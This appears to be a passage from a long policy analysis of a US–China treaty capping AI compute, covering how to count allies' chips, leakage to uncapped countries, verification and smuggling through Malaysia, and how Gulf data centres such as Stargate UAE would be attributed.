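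Allies differ, so a single weight for all of them will be wrong for most. Suppose the 12 units belong to three countries:

- Ally A has 6 units, is 90% likely to side with Washington and would lend half its compute. Its weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
- Ally B has 4 units, is 50% likely to side with Washington and would also lend half. Its weight is 0.25.
- Ally C has 2 units, is 20% likely to side with Washington and would lend a quarter. Its weight is 0.05.

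Together they add 2.7 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.8 units to the American total, a little under a third of what they own. That would set the American limit at 71.2 units under the quota, or China's limit at about 26.3 units under the peg.

No inspector can verify that an ally is 90% loyal, and publishing the figures would be awkward. Washington would have to announce that it expected almost nothing from Ally C, and voters in Ally A might not have known how much compute their country was expected to lend. Broad categories would be easier to defend. For example, an ally with a standing agreement to share compute could count at one half, and every other ally at zero. If only Ally A had such an agreement, the allies would add 3 units. This is close to the more elaborate answer and depends on a document that both sides can read.

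Negotiators have accepted rough weights before. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more.

### What the members of Pax Silica promised

Chinese negotiators who wanted to show that America's partners form a technology bloc would probably begin with Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. It covers supply chains from mineral refining to data centres. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, up from seven at the launch, according to the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026).

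The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships in fields including "compute and semiconductors". Its signatories seek to build trusted networks and data centres, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own policy. No signatory promised to pool chips, give another government priority in using them or defend another member.

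The passage closest to a promise of sharing says that the signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Since the United States leads in most of that technology, this would mainly send American products to the partners, whereas China's fear of a bloc is that compute would flow from the partners to the United States.

On 15 November 2026, days before the Shenzhen summit, ten of the governments signed a firmer text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on two kinds of assets to protect: technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence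 advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They called themselves "aligned partners" and proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security.

This goes further than the 2025 declaration, but the signatories still committed to guarding technology, not to sharing computing power. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text doesn't name China or specify how members will carry out their commitments. Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the records Bureaucracy Times examined did not show how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

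Membership in Pax Silica is also a poor guide to who America's allies are. Of the nine countries that signed with the United States in November, four have mutual defence treaties with it (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) and five do not (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates). Canada, a NATO member, is outside Pax Silica, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics have pointed to this omission.

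### Is it a bloc?

China's government already describes these arrangements as exclusive. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after the signing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed circles around it (reported by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by staff reporters at the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of turning supply chains into instruments of strategic competition.

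Neither statement was about a compute cap, but both could easily be applied to one. If ten governments work together to keep technology from hostile actors, and China believes it is their main target, its negotiators can reasonably say that they face a group and want to count the group's chips. Some Western analysts see the initiative similarly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes Pax Silica as part of an effort to spread American technology, particularly to contain Chinese technology. It adds that others have called the grouping a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

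American negotiators can answer that their partners are separate states with interests of their own, as Europe shows. When the European Union joined Pax Silica in June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", which suggests that the EU did not see joining as handing its computers to someone else. In November, fewer than half of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration at first. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would join the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site.

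The Chinese newspaper article also helps the American side. It calls the declaration's principles feeble and quotes the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which wrote in January that the initiative still had no mechanism for carrying them out. It also cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which found that many middle powers are joining every AI grouping instead of choosing sides. If this is true, China has little reason to count those countries' chips as American.

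Both governments would have to contradict themselves somewhat in negotiations. Beijing says that nobody should divide AI into blocs, but it would have to define which countries belong to a bloc in order to count it. The State Department calls Pax Silica a "coalition" with a "common baseline", but American negotiators would have to stress how little its members owe one another.

On compute, the texts support the American position. A country's signature on either declaration is very weak evidence that it would lend its chips, so membership alone should carry no weight. China has a stronger case on supply, since countries that jointly keep chipmaking technology from it can slow its growth without lending the United States a chip. But that harm would be the same whether the members owned 12 units or none, so adding their data centres to the American total would be a poor way to measure it.

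### An allied AI project

This assessment would change if the United States and its allies trained frontier models together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a US-led coalition of democracies should develop superintelligence. One of his models was the 1943 Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He suggested that Britain would be useful for its AI researchers, and Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain.

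Under such a project, China would no longer have to guess what allies might do in a crisis, because their chips would already be in use on a joint model. If the allies committed 6 of their 12 units, those 6 should count in full, since the United States would share in whatever they produced, and the other 6 could stay at zero. The American limit would then be 69 under the quota, or China's would be 27 under the peg. Giving every ally a weight of one half produces the same numbers, but with a joint project inspectors could check which data centres the allies had committed, and each ally would decide for itself whether to be counted.

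The wartime example also shows that pooling can end abruptly. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear information, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. An ally might similarly contribute chips to a joint project and later lose access to the models. This would make little difference to China, because the United States would keep what the chips had produced. The ally, however, has reason to insist on holding its own copies of the models.

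If the treaty counted only formal projects, governments would have a reason to avoid them. An American company could instead rent the same 6 units from allied cloud firms on long contracts and train the same model. The treaty would have to count American companies' long-term rentals too, perhaps through the rental ceilings proposed earlier. But a project that the allies ran without the United States would create another competitor, and China would have no more reason than the United States to count that project's chips on the American side.

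### Consent, changes of side and disputed allies

A treaty generally can't impose duties on a country that has not consented to it. A shared quota avoids this problem by making the United States responsible for chips it does not own. If the allies in the example buy 3 more units, the United States has to shut down 3 of its own or use export controls to block the purchase. Blocking it would restrict the allies because of an agreement they had no part in. Under the peg, companies in Tokyo or London that bought those 3 units would unintentionally raise China's limit by 1.

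The obvious remedy is for each ally to make a separate pledge, as West Germany did over its Pershing missiles. Each ally would accept a numerical limit in exchange for something like a guaranteed supply of chips or a seat at treaty reviews. Allies would surely want better terms than the January export rule gave America's partners.

Stranger problems arise when countries change sides. Suppose an ally with 4 units becomes neutral. Under the shared quota, the United States may now hold 67 units instead of 63. Under the peg, China's limit falls from 29 units to about 27.7, so it has to switch off chips. If the country instead joins China, and China's partners count toward its 25 units as America's allies count toward the 75, China must cut its own compute from 23 units to 19. Both powers would therefore have a reason to leave new alliances undeclared.

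A country's standing can also change quickly without any change in its treaties. The Biden administration's 2025 framework put India in the restricted Tier 2. The next year, Washington welcomed India into Pax Silica as a trusted partner, which the Carnegie Endowment calls a volte-face. A compute treaty whose counts followed such judgements would need constant recalculation. The counts would be steadier if the two powers fixed the list of counted allies at signature and changed it only at scheduled reviews, with enough notice for both to adjust.

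The list of allies still has to be settled, and sources disagree even about who belongs to Pax Silica. ITIF counts seven original signatories, but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names nine founding members, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Bean puts the present membership at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, one more than the 25 signatories ITIF counts. CEPA argued that the initiative needed a clear definition of who qualifies.

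In the example, the ratio depends on how the neutrals' 4 units are counted. With both blocs counted in full, it is about 3.2:1, rising to 3.4:1 if the neutrals count as American allies and falling to 2.8:1 if they count as China's partners. A general definition of "ally" is unlikely to settle such cases, because each government will interpret it to help its own count. An annex that lists each country and its weight would give them less to argue about later.

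Some countries will object to being listed under either power. These countries could be given a chip number in the annex without being placed on either side. The two powers could accept the number without agreeing on a country's loyalties, just as Washington and Moscow signed unequal submarine limits in 1972 while disagreeing about why they were unequal.

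## Limiting compute growth in countries outside the treaty

An annex that gives each country a chip number goes out of date if those countries keep building. In the running example, a treaty limits the United States to 75 units of compute and China to 25, while all other countries hold 18. The treaty stops growth in the combined US and Chinese total of 100 units but lets the other countries keep building, and it gives them new reasons to do so.

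### How a cap pushes compute abroad

Leakage, the growth that the cap itself causes, would probably happen like this:

1. American and Chinese companies that have reached their limits stop ordering chips, apart from replacements. These orders are enormous. Broadcom supplies Google with AI processors called TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100-equivalents. At the start of that year, all the countries outside the US and China held about 2.7 million between them.
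2. Chipmakers look for other customers and cut prices if they have to. Nvidia could do this fairly easily, because its chips already go to buyers of every kind.
3. Companies move projects abroad. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They built AI models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home.
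4. Companies from the capped countries rent the new data centres, and end up using more compute than their national limit allows without owning another chip.

The Malaysian government said it was checking the story about the engineers. If the story is accurate, the last two steps have already happened under American export controls. Those controls limit what Chinese companies can buy but not what American companies can buy at home. A treaty would give American companies the same motive to go abroad that Chinese companies have now.

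### How fast could other countries grow?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the uncapped states' 18 units would grow to 59 after one year, pass the two powers' combined 100 after about 17 months, and reach 196 after two years.

But growth has slowed since the boom of 2023. Epoch AI found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. At that rate, the 18 units would become 47 after one year and 122 after two.

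The uncapped states would have bought many of these chips anyway, so much of this growth is not leakage. The example starts with 118 units worldwide, so 2.6-fold growth means chipmakers expect to sell about 189 new units in the first year. About 160 of those would have gone to the United States and China. If a quarter of the cancelled orders found buyers elsewhere, the uncapped states would gain 40 units from leakage on top of their normal growth and end the year with 87 instead of 47.

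The supply of chips would therefore allow growth even faster than 3.3-fold, but power and money probably would not. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws up to 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. If each unit is 150,000 H100-equivalents, 18 units equal 2.7 million, and going from 18 units to 196 would take about 38 more sites of that size. They would need roughly 42 gigawatts and $1.3 trillion.

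The world's AI chips drew only tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even the five largest American buyers were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. Newer chips need less power for the same work, which would reduce the total power needed, but the world's stock has also more than doubled since January, so each unit is now larger. Chipmakers would also cut production after losing their biggest customers. The figure of 196 is therefore best read as an upper bound.

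If the two powers also limited chip exports, growth would depend on the export quota instead of demand. The last row below assumes a quota of 6 units a year, no smuggling, and no local chip production.

| Growth in uncapped states | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (average since 2022) | 18 | 59 | 196 |
| 2.6-fold a year (latest year) | 18 | 47 | 122 |
| Exports limited to 6 units a year | 18 | 24 | 30 |

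An export quota does not limit improvements in software. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, two years from now 30 units could train a model that would take 270 today. American and Chinese companies could use the same methods, so the ratios would not change, but that would do little to reassure a government that fears the technology itself. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts AI research as well as chips because of these software improvements.

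H100-equivalents also don't capture some hardware improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when total compute grew 2.6-fold. A country that bought only the newest chips could therefore gain more of this capacity than its official count showed.

### Why most countries might not sign

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce, so countries join and stay only if it suits them. Countries outside such a treaty can free-ride, which means benefiting from other countries' restraint without restraining themselves.

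A small example, similar to the game in Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation*, illustrates the problem. Suppose there are 20 countries. Each one that holds back on AI loses benefits worth 10 but makes all 20 safer, which is worth 4 to each of them.

Suppose each country that limits its compute growth gives up 10 and makes every country, including itself, safer by 4. One country acting alone would lose 6 overall, and two would lose 2 each. Three would each gain 12 in safety and come out ahead by 2, so a treaty among three is worthwhile. It is also stable, because if one country left, the other two would no longer find it worth continuing, and the one that left would lose its net gain of 2. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gets safety worth 12 without limiting its compute, and joining would mean giving up 10 for an extra 4.

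If all 20 countries held back, each would be ahead by 70. The treaty stops at three members because the gains from cooperation are large enough for a small group to benefit without the others. If each country's restraint were worth only 0.52 to each country, even a treaty with 19 members would give each of them just 9.88 (19 × 0.52), less than the 10 each gives up by holding back. All 20 would have to join, and each would be ahead by just 0.4. Barrett reached the same conclusion more generally, finding that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200 countries together only when there is little to gain from it.

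This seems to contradict Scher and colleagues' belief that the United States and China could bring in or suppress the other potential AI developers.

These views can be reconciled. In the example, members can penalize an outsider only by giving up their own restraint, which would penalize every other country too. The United States and China could also withhold chips. The fourth country loses 6 by joining, so it would sign if staying out meant losing access to chips worth 7, and so would the other 16. Barrett likewise concluded that the real obstacle is deterring free-riders rather than making members comply.

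Chip denial is a strong deterrent only if the United States and China refuse the same customers, and each could earn money and goodwill by selling to those the other turned away. The threat is also weak against a country that already has a large stock of chips or can make its own. A cap on members' imports reduces the reward for joining. If each member may import only 1 unit of compute and a non-member can smuggle in half a unit, joining gains a country only half a unit, and its government might decide that this isn't enough to justify accepting inspections.

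### Could a country profit by staying out?

Shipowners often register their vessels in countries with lax rules, and AI companies might do the same by looking for a *compute haven*, a country that hosts chips not subject to any treaty limit and rents them to anyone. As more countries signed the treaty, companies would have fewer places to go, so the remaining havens could charge more and a country might earn more by refusing to sign.

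A compute haven needs a steady supply of imported chips, whereas lax shipping rules cost a country almost nothing, and this difference weakens the argument. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a haven's business would shrink if it could not buy replacements. Its larger data centres would also be easy to find. The argument is much stronger against a training threshold, because a haven with a thousand chips could carry out a forbidden run.

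Scher and colleagues designed their draft to cut off a haven's supply. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. Restricting those chips would put pressure on the country's whole economy, not just its AI companies.

Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues add that members could also end these rentals and even block non-members' access to finished models. Their draft encourages members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries, but does not require it.

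As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that a non-member country was working toward superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware there. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack any later project there.

These threats are meant for a treaty whose supporters think that one forbidden project could kill everyone. They would be disproportionate under a compute cap intended to preserve a balance between two countries. Nobody could plausibly call it self-defence to bomb a data centre in Malaysia because it had added one unit to the world's total. Of the draft's measures, only the sales ban and economic sanctions could realistically carry over to a compute cap.

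### Five ways to limit growth

| Remedy | What triggers it | Main cost | How it could break the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling for each country | A country reaches its ceiling | Countries outside the treaty lose planned data centres | One power lets its friends exceed their ceilings |
| Supply limits at the chipmakers | Sales reach an annual quota | Chipmakers and their host countries lose revenue | The powers disagree about who should get the chips |
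| Escalator clause | Uncapped states pass a stated total | Total compute rises | One power helps a friend build in order to raise its own limit |
| Non-circumvention clause | A party uses another country to evade its limit | Cloud companies must reveal their customers | Each side makes accusations that nobody can prove |
| Membership with access to chips | A country accepts or refuses inspections | The powers must supply the members | A member builds up a stock and leaves |

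*Country ceilings* can add up to a large total even if each one is low. The 2025 US framework allowed most countries about 50,000 high-end chips each. If a hundred countries used their full allowance, they would hold 5 million chips, nearly twice what all third states had at the start of 2026. The treaty would therefore also need a limit on the combined total. Larger economies would surely ask for higher ceilings than small ones.

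*Supply limits* are easier to enforce because few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared AI chips with the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's governing council limit annual world production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth.

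Most of those companies are in American-allied countries or Taiwan, so their governments would have to agree to the quotas. China would have to limit Huawei's exports too. Huawei would lose little from this at present, but Beijing might be reluctant to give up foreign markets that it hopes to win later.

An *escalator clause* needs a formula for dividing the increase. Suppose the clause applies when the uncapped states pass 30 units, and they reach 59. If the two powers divide the excess of 29 units 3:1, in proportion to their limits, the US limit rises to about 97 units and China's to about 32, which keeps the ratio the same but widens the gap from 50 units to about 65. If they split the excess equally, the limits become 89.5 and 39.5, which keeps the gap at 50 but lowers the ratio to about 2.3:1. China would probably prefer an equal split and the United States a proportional one, so they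 should agree on the formula before signing.

The clause also lets the two powers add compute at home when uncapped states add theirs. If the uncapped states reached 196 units, the two powers' combined limit would rise from 100 to 266. That is still much less than they would have without a treaty, but it is hard to call a cap. Drafters could reduce the temptation to abuse the clause by not counting compute that either party had sold, financed or rented. The naval escalator clause of 1930 had no such exclusion, but it had less need for one because a navy could not rent cruisers back from France.

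A *non-circumvention clause* deals directly with the last step of leakage. If American companies rented 20 of the 59 units abroad, the United States would be using 95 units under a limit of 75. A general promise not to evade the treaty would lead to arguments about motive, because a company can always say it chose Malaysia for cheap electricity. A list of forbidden acts, such as renting above an agreed ceiling or financing a foreign company's chips in exchange for priority in using them, would be clearer. But the clause can't stop countries from building for their own use, which accounts for most of the growth to 47 units.

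*Membership* offers chips to countries that accept the rules. Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement is meant to ensure safe use, so on its own it would not limit how much compute certified countries could acquire. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the agreement by making access to large numbers of the newest chips less important.

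The main danger is stockpiling. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Their draft therefore approves chip sales to members by default but requires the governing council to agree unanimously before anyone sells them chipmaking equipment.

The remedies work best in combination. Supply limits do most to slow growth, and a non-circumvention clause covers the rentals they miss. Membership gives other governments a reason to cooperate with both. An escalator clause is worth having as an alternative to withdrawal if its trigger is high enough to give the supply limits time to work first. With exports at 6 units a year, a trigger of 30 units would give them about two years.

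### Testing the rules in Southeast Asia

All these remedies require knowing how many chips a country has. Malaysia is a good test case because it has a large data centre industry, says it wants to obey export controls, and belongs to neither side.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the gap would correspond to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion is crude because the records cover whole servers, and differences in how the two customs services classify goods could explain some of the gap.

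Researchers found the gap from trade statistics, without entering a Malaysian warehouse, which is encouraging for inspectors. But they needed honest Chinese records. The shipments were illegal under American law but not Chinese law, so Chinese customs officers had no strong reason to hide them. Under a cap, each imported server would count against China's limit, so the records might become less complete.

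Tracing individual shipments accounts for very little of the gap in the trade records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS investigation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of that gap. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and expects the true volume to be far higher, so an inspector who relied on such documents would miss nearly all of the diverted chips.

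Import figures can also mislead. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million two years earlier. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but many could have been for new Malaysian data centres, and buyers were also rushing to order before the American framework due to take effect that May. A treaty would probably cause a similar rush. Negotiators could discourage it by setting each country's starting number as of a date before the talks became public.

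Malaysia's government has partly responded to American pressure. In February 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, denied that the country was a route for smuggling chips and said that its Strategic Trade Act covers the export, transit and transshipment of semiconductors (WorldECR, *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments*, 2025). The next month he said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025).

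In June 2025, after the story about the engineers, Malaysia's trade ministry offered to help other governments monitor sensitive goods but left rentals to data centres, which it said "are free to make their own commercial decisions" (The Standard's *Malaysia verifying report of Chinese firm bypassing US tech curbs*). This did not conflict with US export controls at the time, and as late as April 2026 Epoch AI noted that they generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China.

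Washington changed course in November 2026 and tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, to close what CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls a loophole used by Chinese firms. The controls amount to a unilateral supply limit and non-circumvention rule. They show that the United States can act against leakage without the host countries' consent, but they came 20 months after the engineers' trip. If a treaty's members were equally slow, and compute in uncapped states grew 2.6-fold a year, the 18 units would reach about 88 before anyone acted.

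A joint treaty would need China's help with similar measures against American renters. In 2025 Beijing said it opposed coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with China, but it would have to accept such restrictions under a cap. Southeast Asian governments would then face pressure from both powers and could no longer seek one's support against the other. This would make the treaty easier to enforce but much less popular in the region.

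### What a non-party would have to agree to

Outsiders can estimate a country's compute without its permission. Epoch AI maintains a database of such estimates, based on customs and production records. Intelligence services can also look for buildings and power lines. Scher and colleagues think these services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cap on total compute could tolerate some undetected small sites, but outside observers would still not know who owned or rented the chips in the large ones.

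*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that inspectors could use immediately, which is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because there are few chipmakers and many places to hide a building. They also point out that export controls make the job easier, since fewer governments then have enough chips to matter.

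Before the two powers could rely on a count, a non-party would have to agree to the following:

- It gives the inspectors its import and re-export records, including the importers' names and the chips' serial numbers.
- It makes every data centre above a certain size register its chips, and report any move in advance. Scher and colleagues would have their members update such a register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of transfers.
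- It lets inspectors enter those sites, count the chips and leave cameras behind.
- It requires owners to disclose their parent companies and their largest customers, so that the inspectors can apply the attribution rule and any ceiling on rentals.

Chips that report their own location could eventually replace some visits. Such a chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the signal delay reveals roughly where the chip is. The method is not yet secure, because an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

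None of these steps obliges the country to accept a limit. A government could refuse a cap but still let inspectors count its chips, which is a much smaller request. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Malaysia's offer to help monitor trade suggests that it might accept the first item on the list. The last item would be harder to accept, since it conflicts with the ministry's position that data centres may choose their own customers.

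If a country refused inspections, the treaty could use the top of the estimated range for its compute when dividing up the export quota. A country with somewhere between 1 and 3 units would count as having 3, so it could import less until it let inspectors in. The escalator clause should use the middle of the range, because using the top would mean that a government could raise the US and Chinese limits by keeping inspectors out.

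## The Gulf states: large sites, foreign owners

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan AI data centres that would draw at least 11 gigawatts (GW) between them. Very little of this capacity has been built, and American companies will use much of what is closest to completion. Treaty negotiators would therefore have to decide how to count sites that are mostly unbuilt and that serve companies from another country.

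### Running, under construction and announced

The biggest project under way is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the UAE and US governments announced in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42, an Emirati AI company, as leader of a consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for the American company OpenAI.

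Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimated that no part of the site was running on 18 November 2026. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to start around 1 December, with 200 megawatts (MW) and 253,000 H100-equivalents, and the site to reach its full 1 GW in about January 2028, with 2.02 million H100-equivalents. But its newest satellite image was a year old and predated the Iran war, so the first buildings could easily be late.

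Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, a state-backed AI company. By the start of September, Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Eastmoney's *沙特主权财富基金PIF旗下Humain启动百兆瓦级数据中心建设* (2026) gives 2028 as the opening date. Humain has also invited bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, with an option to double it (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). It has so far only chosen an infrastructure contractor for a planned 6 GW campus (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

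Chip deliveries are lagging behind construction plans. Humain's October agreement with Nvidia would add as much as 84 MW of capacity, or about 27,000 processors, from late 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

| Project | State in early December 2026 | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Due to start this month | 200 MW | 253,000 |
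| Stargate UAE, remainder | Expected around 2028 | 800 MW | 1.8 million |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Announced | 4,000 MW | 8 million |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | Deliveries due from late 2026 | 84 MW | 106,000 |
| Red Sea campus, first phase | Under construction | 100 MW | 200,000 |
| Riyadh site | Out to tender | 100 MW | 200,000 |
| Red Sea campus, remainder | Announced | 1,400 MW | 2.8 million |
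| Humain's largest campus | Contractor chosen | 6,000 MW | 12 million |

Only the chip figures for Stargate UAE come from Epoch AI. The others are calculated from its ratios for that site, about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Humain's Nvidia chips and 2,021 for everything later. The rows may overlap, since Humain's Nvidia chips could be going into data centres listed in other rows. The table leaves out older data centres, such as Amazon's in the UAE, and whatever Humain already runs.

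The table totals about 25 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A ranking that counts planned sites as existing ones can therefore greatly overstate the Gulf's compute. A ranking by Voronoi, a data visualisation site, lists ten leading countries as operating the equivalent of 79 million H100s between them. Even if the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach only about 52 million, so the ranking probably includes planned sites.

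### Who gets the chips, and on what terms

Under the 2025 deal, the UAE could import about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to press reports discussed in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres on the campus would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Saudi Arabia was to get about 1 GW of computing power, starting with 18,000 chips.

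The governments disclosed much less about security. Just Security noted that outsiders did not know who could use the data centres remotely, what Washington could inspect, or how it could punish violations.

Washington at first licensed sales to G42 case by case. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, those licences were contentious, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced them with a standing list, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Those on the list can receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. They are UAE government agencies, G42, the related company Core42, and named American companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

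The exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. G42 may still be able to rent computing time to someone who isn't on it, because US controls generally did not cover rentals until late 2026. The Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November (Combs 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*), so some of July's terms may already have changed.

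Under the July rule, the Commerce Department also expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027. If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that their approval expires automatically that day unless the department acts. The department's explanation of the rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves.

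The UAE is now in the same export group as NATO members, although it is the group's only member that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so Humain still depends on individual licences. The UAE may not keep this status. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule over reports of technology reaching China. She also objected to it because, she said, the sheikh behind G42 had secretly bought a 49% stake in a Trump family crypto company.

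### Whose total would Stargate UAE enter?

Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns Stargate UAE's chips and that OpenAI uses them. On that assumption, the four attribution rules give these answers:

| Rule | Now | If G42 becomes American |
|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE | UAE |
| Direct owner | UAE | United States, unless an Emirati subsidiary holds the chips |
| Ultimate parent | UAE | United States, if control moves too |
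| User | United States | United States |

The combined rule proposed earlier assigns chips outside the United States and China to the parent company's country. It would put the first 253,000 H100-equivalents on the Emirati list and count OpenAI's use against a ceiling on American rentals. If G42 became an American company, the chips would move to the American list.

In the running example, a unit is 150,000 H100-equivalents and the American limit is 75 units. The move would use up 1.7 units at first and 13.5 units, or 18% of the limit, once the site reached 1 GW. American export officials want G42 to be an American company, but an American treaty negotiator might prefer it to stay Emirati.

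G42 could also move its headquarters without changing who controls it. If Sheikh Tahnoun controlled a G42 based in Delaware, inspectors applying a strict parent rule would trace the chips back to Abu Dhabi.

The four fifths of the chips meant for American companies raise a similar problem. Just Security pointed out that G42 might own the entire cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their part. Those companies would then use the chips without owning them, and every chip would be on the Emirati list.

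### What the Iran war changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September, according to The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE and warned that the site was a potential target. Stargate UAE is near an air base that American troops use.

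Emirati planners now expect to spread most of the 5 GW across the country instead of building it on one campus. They are also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

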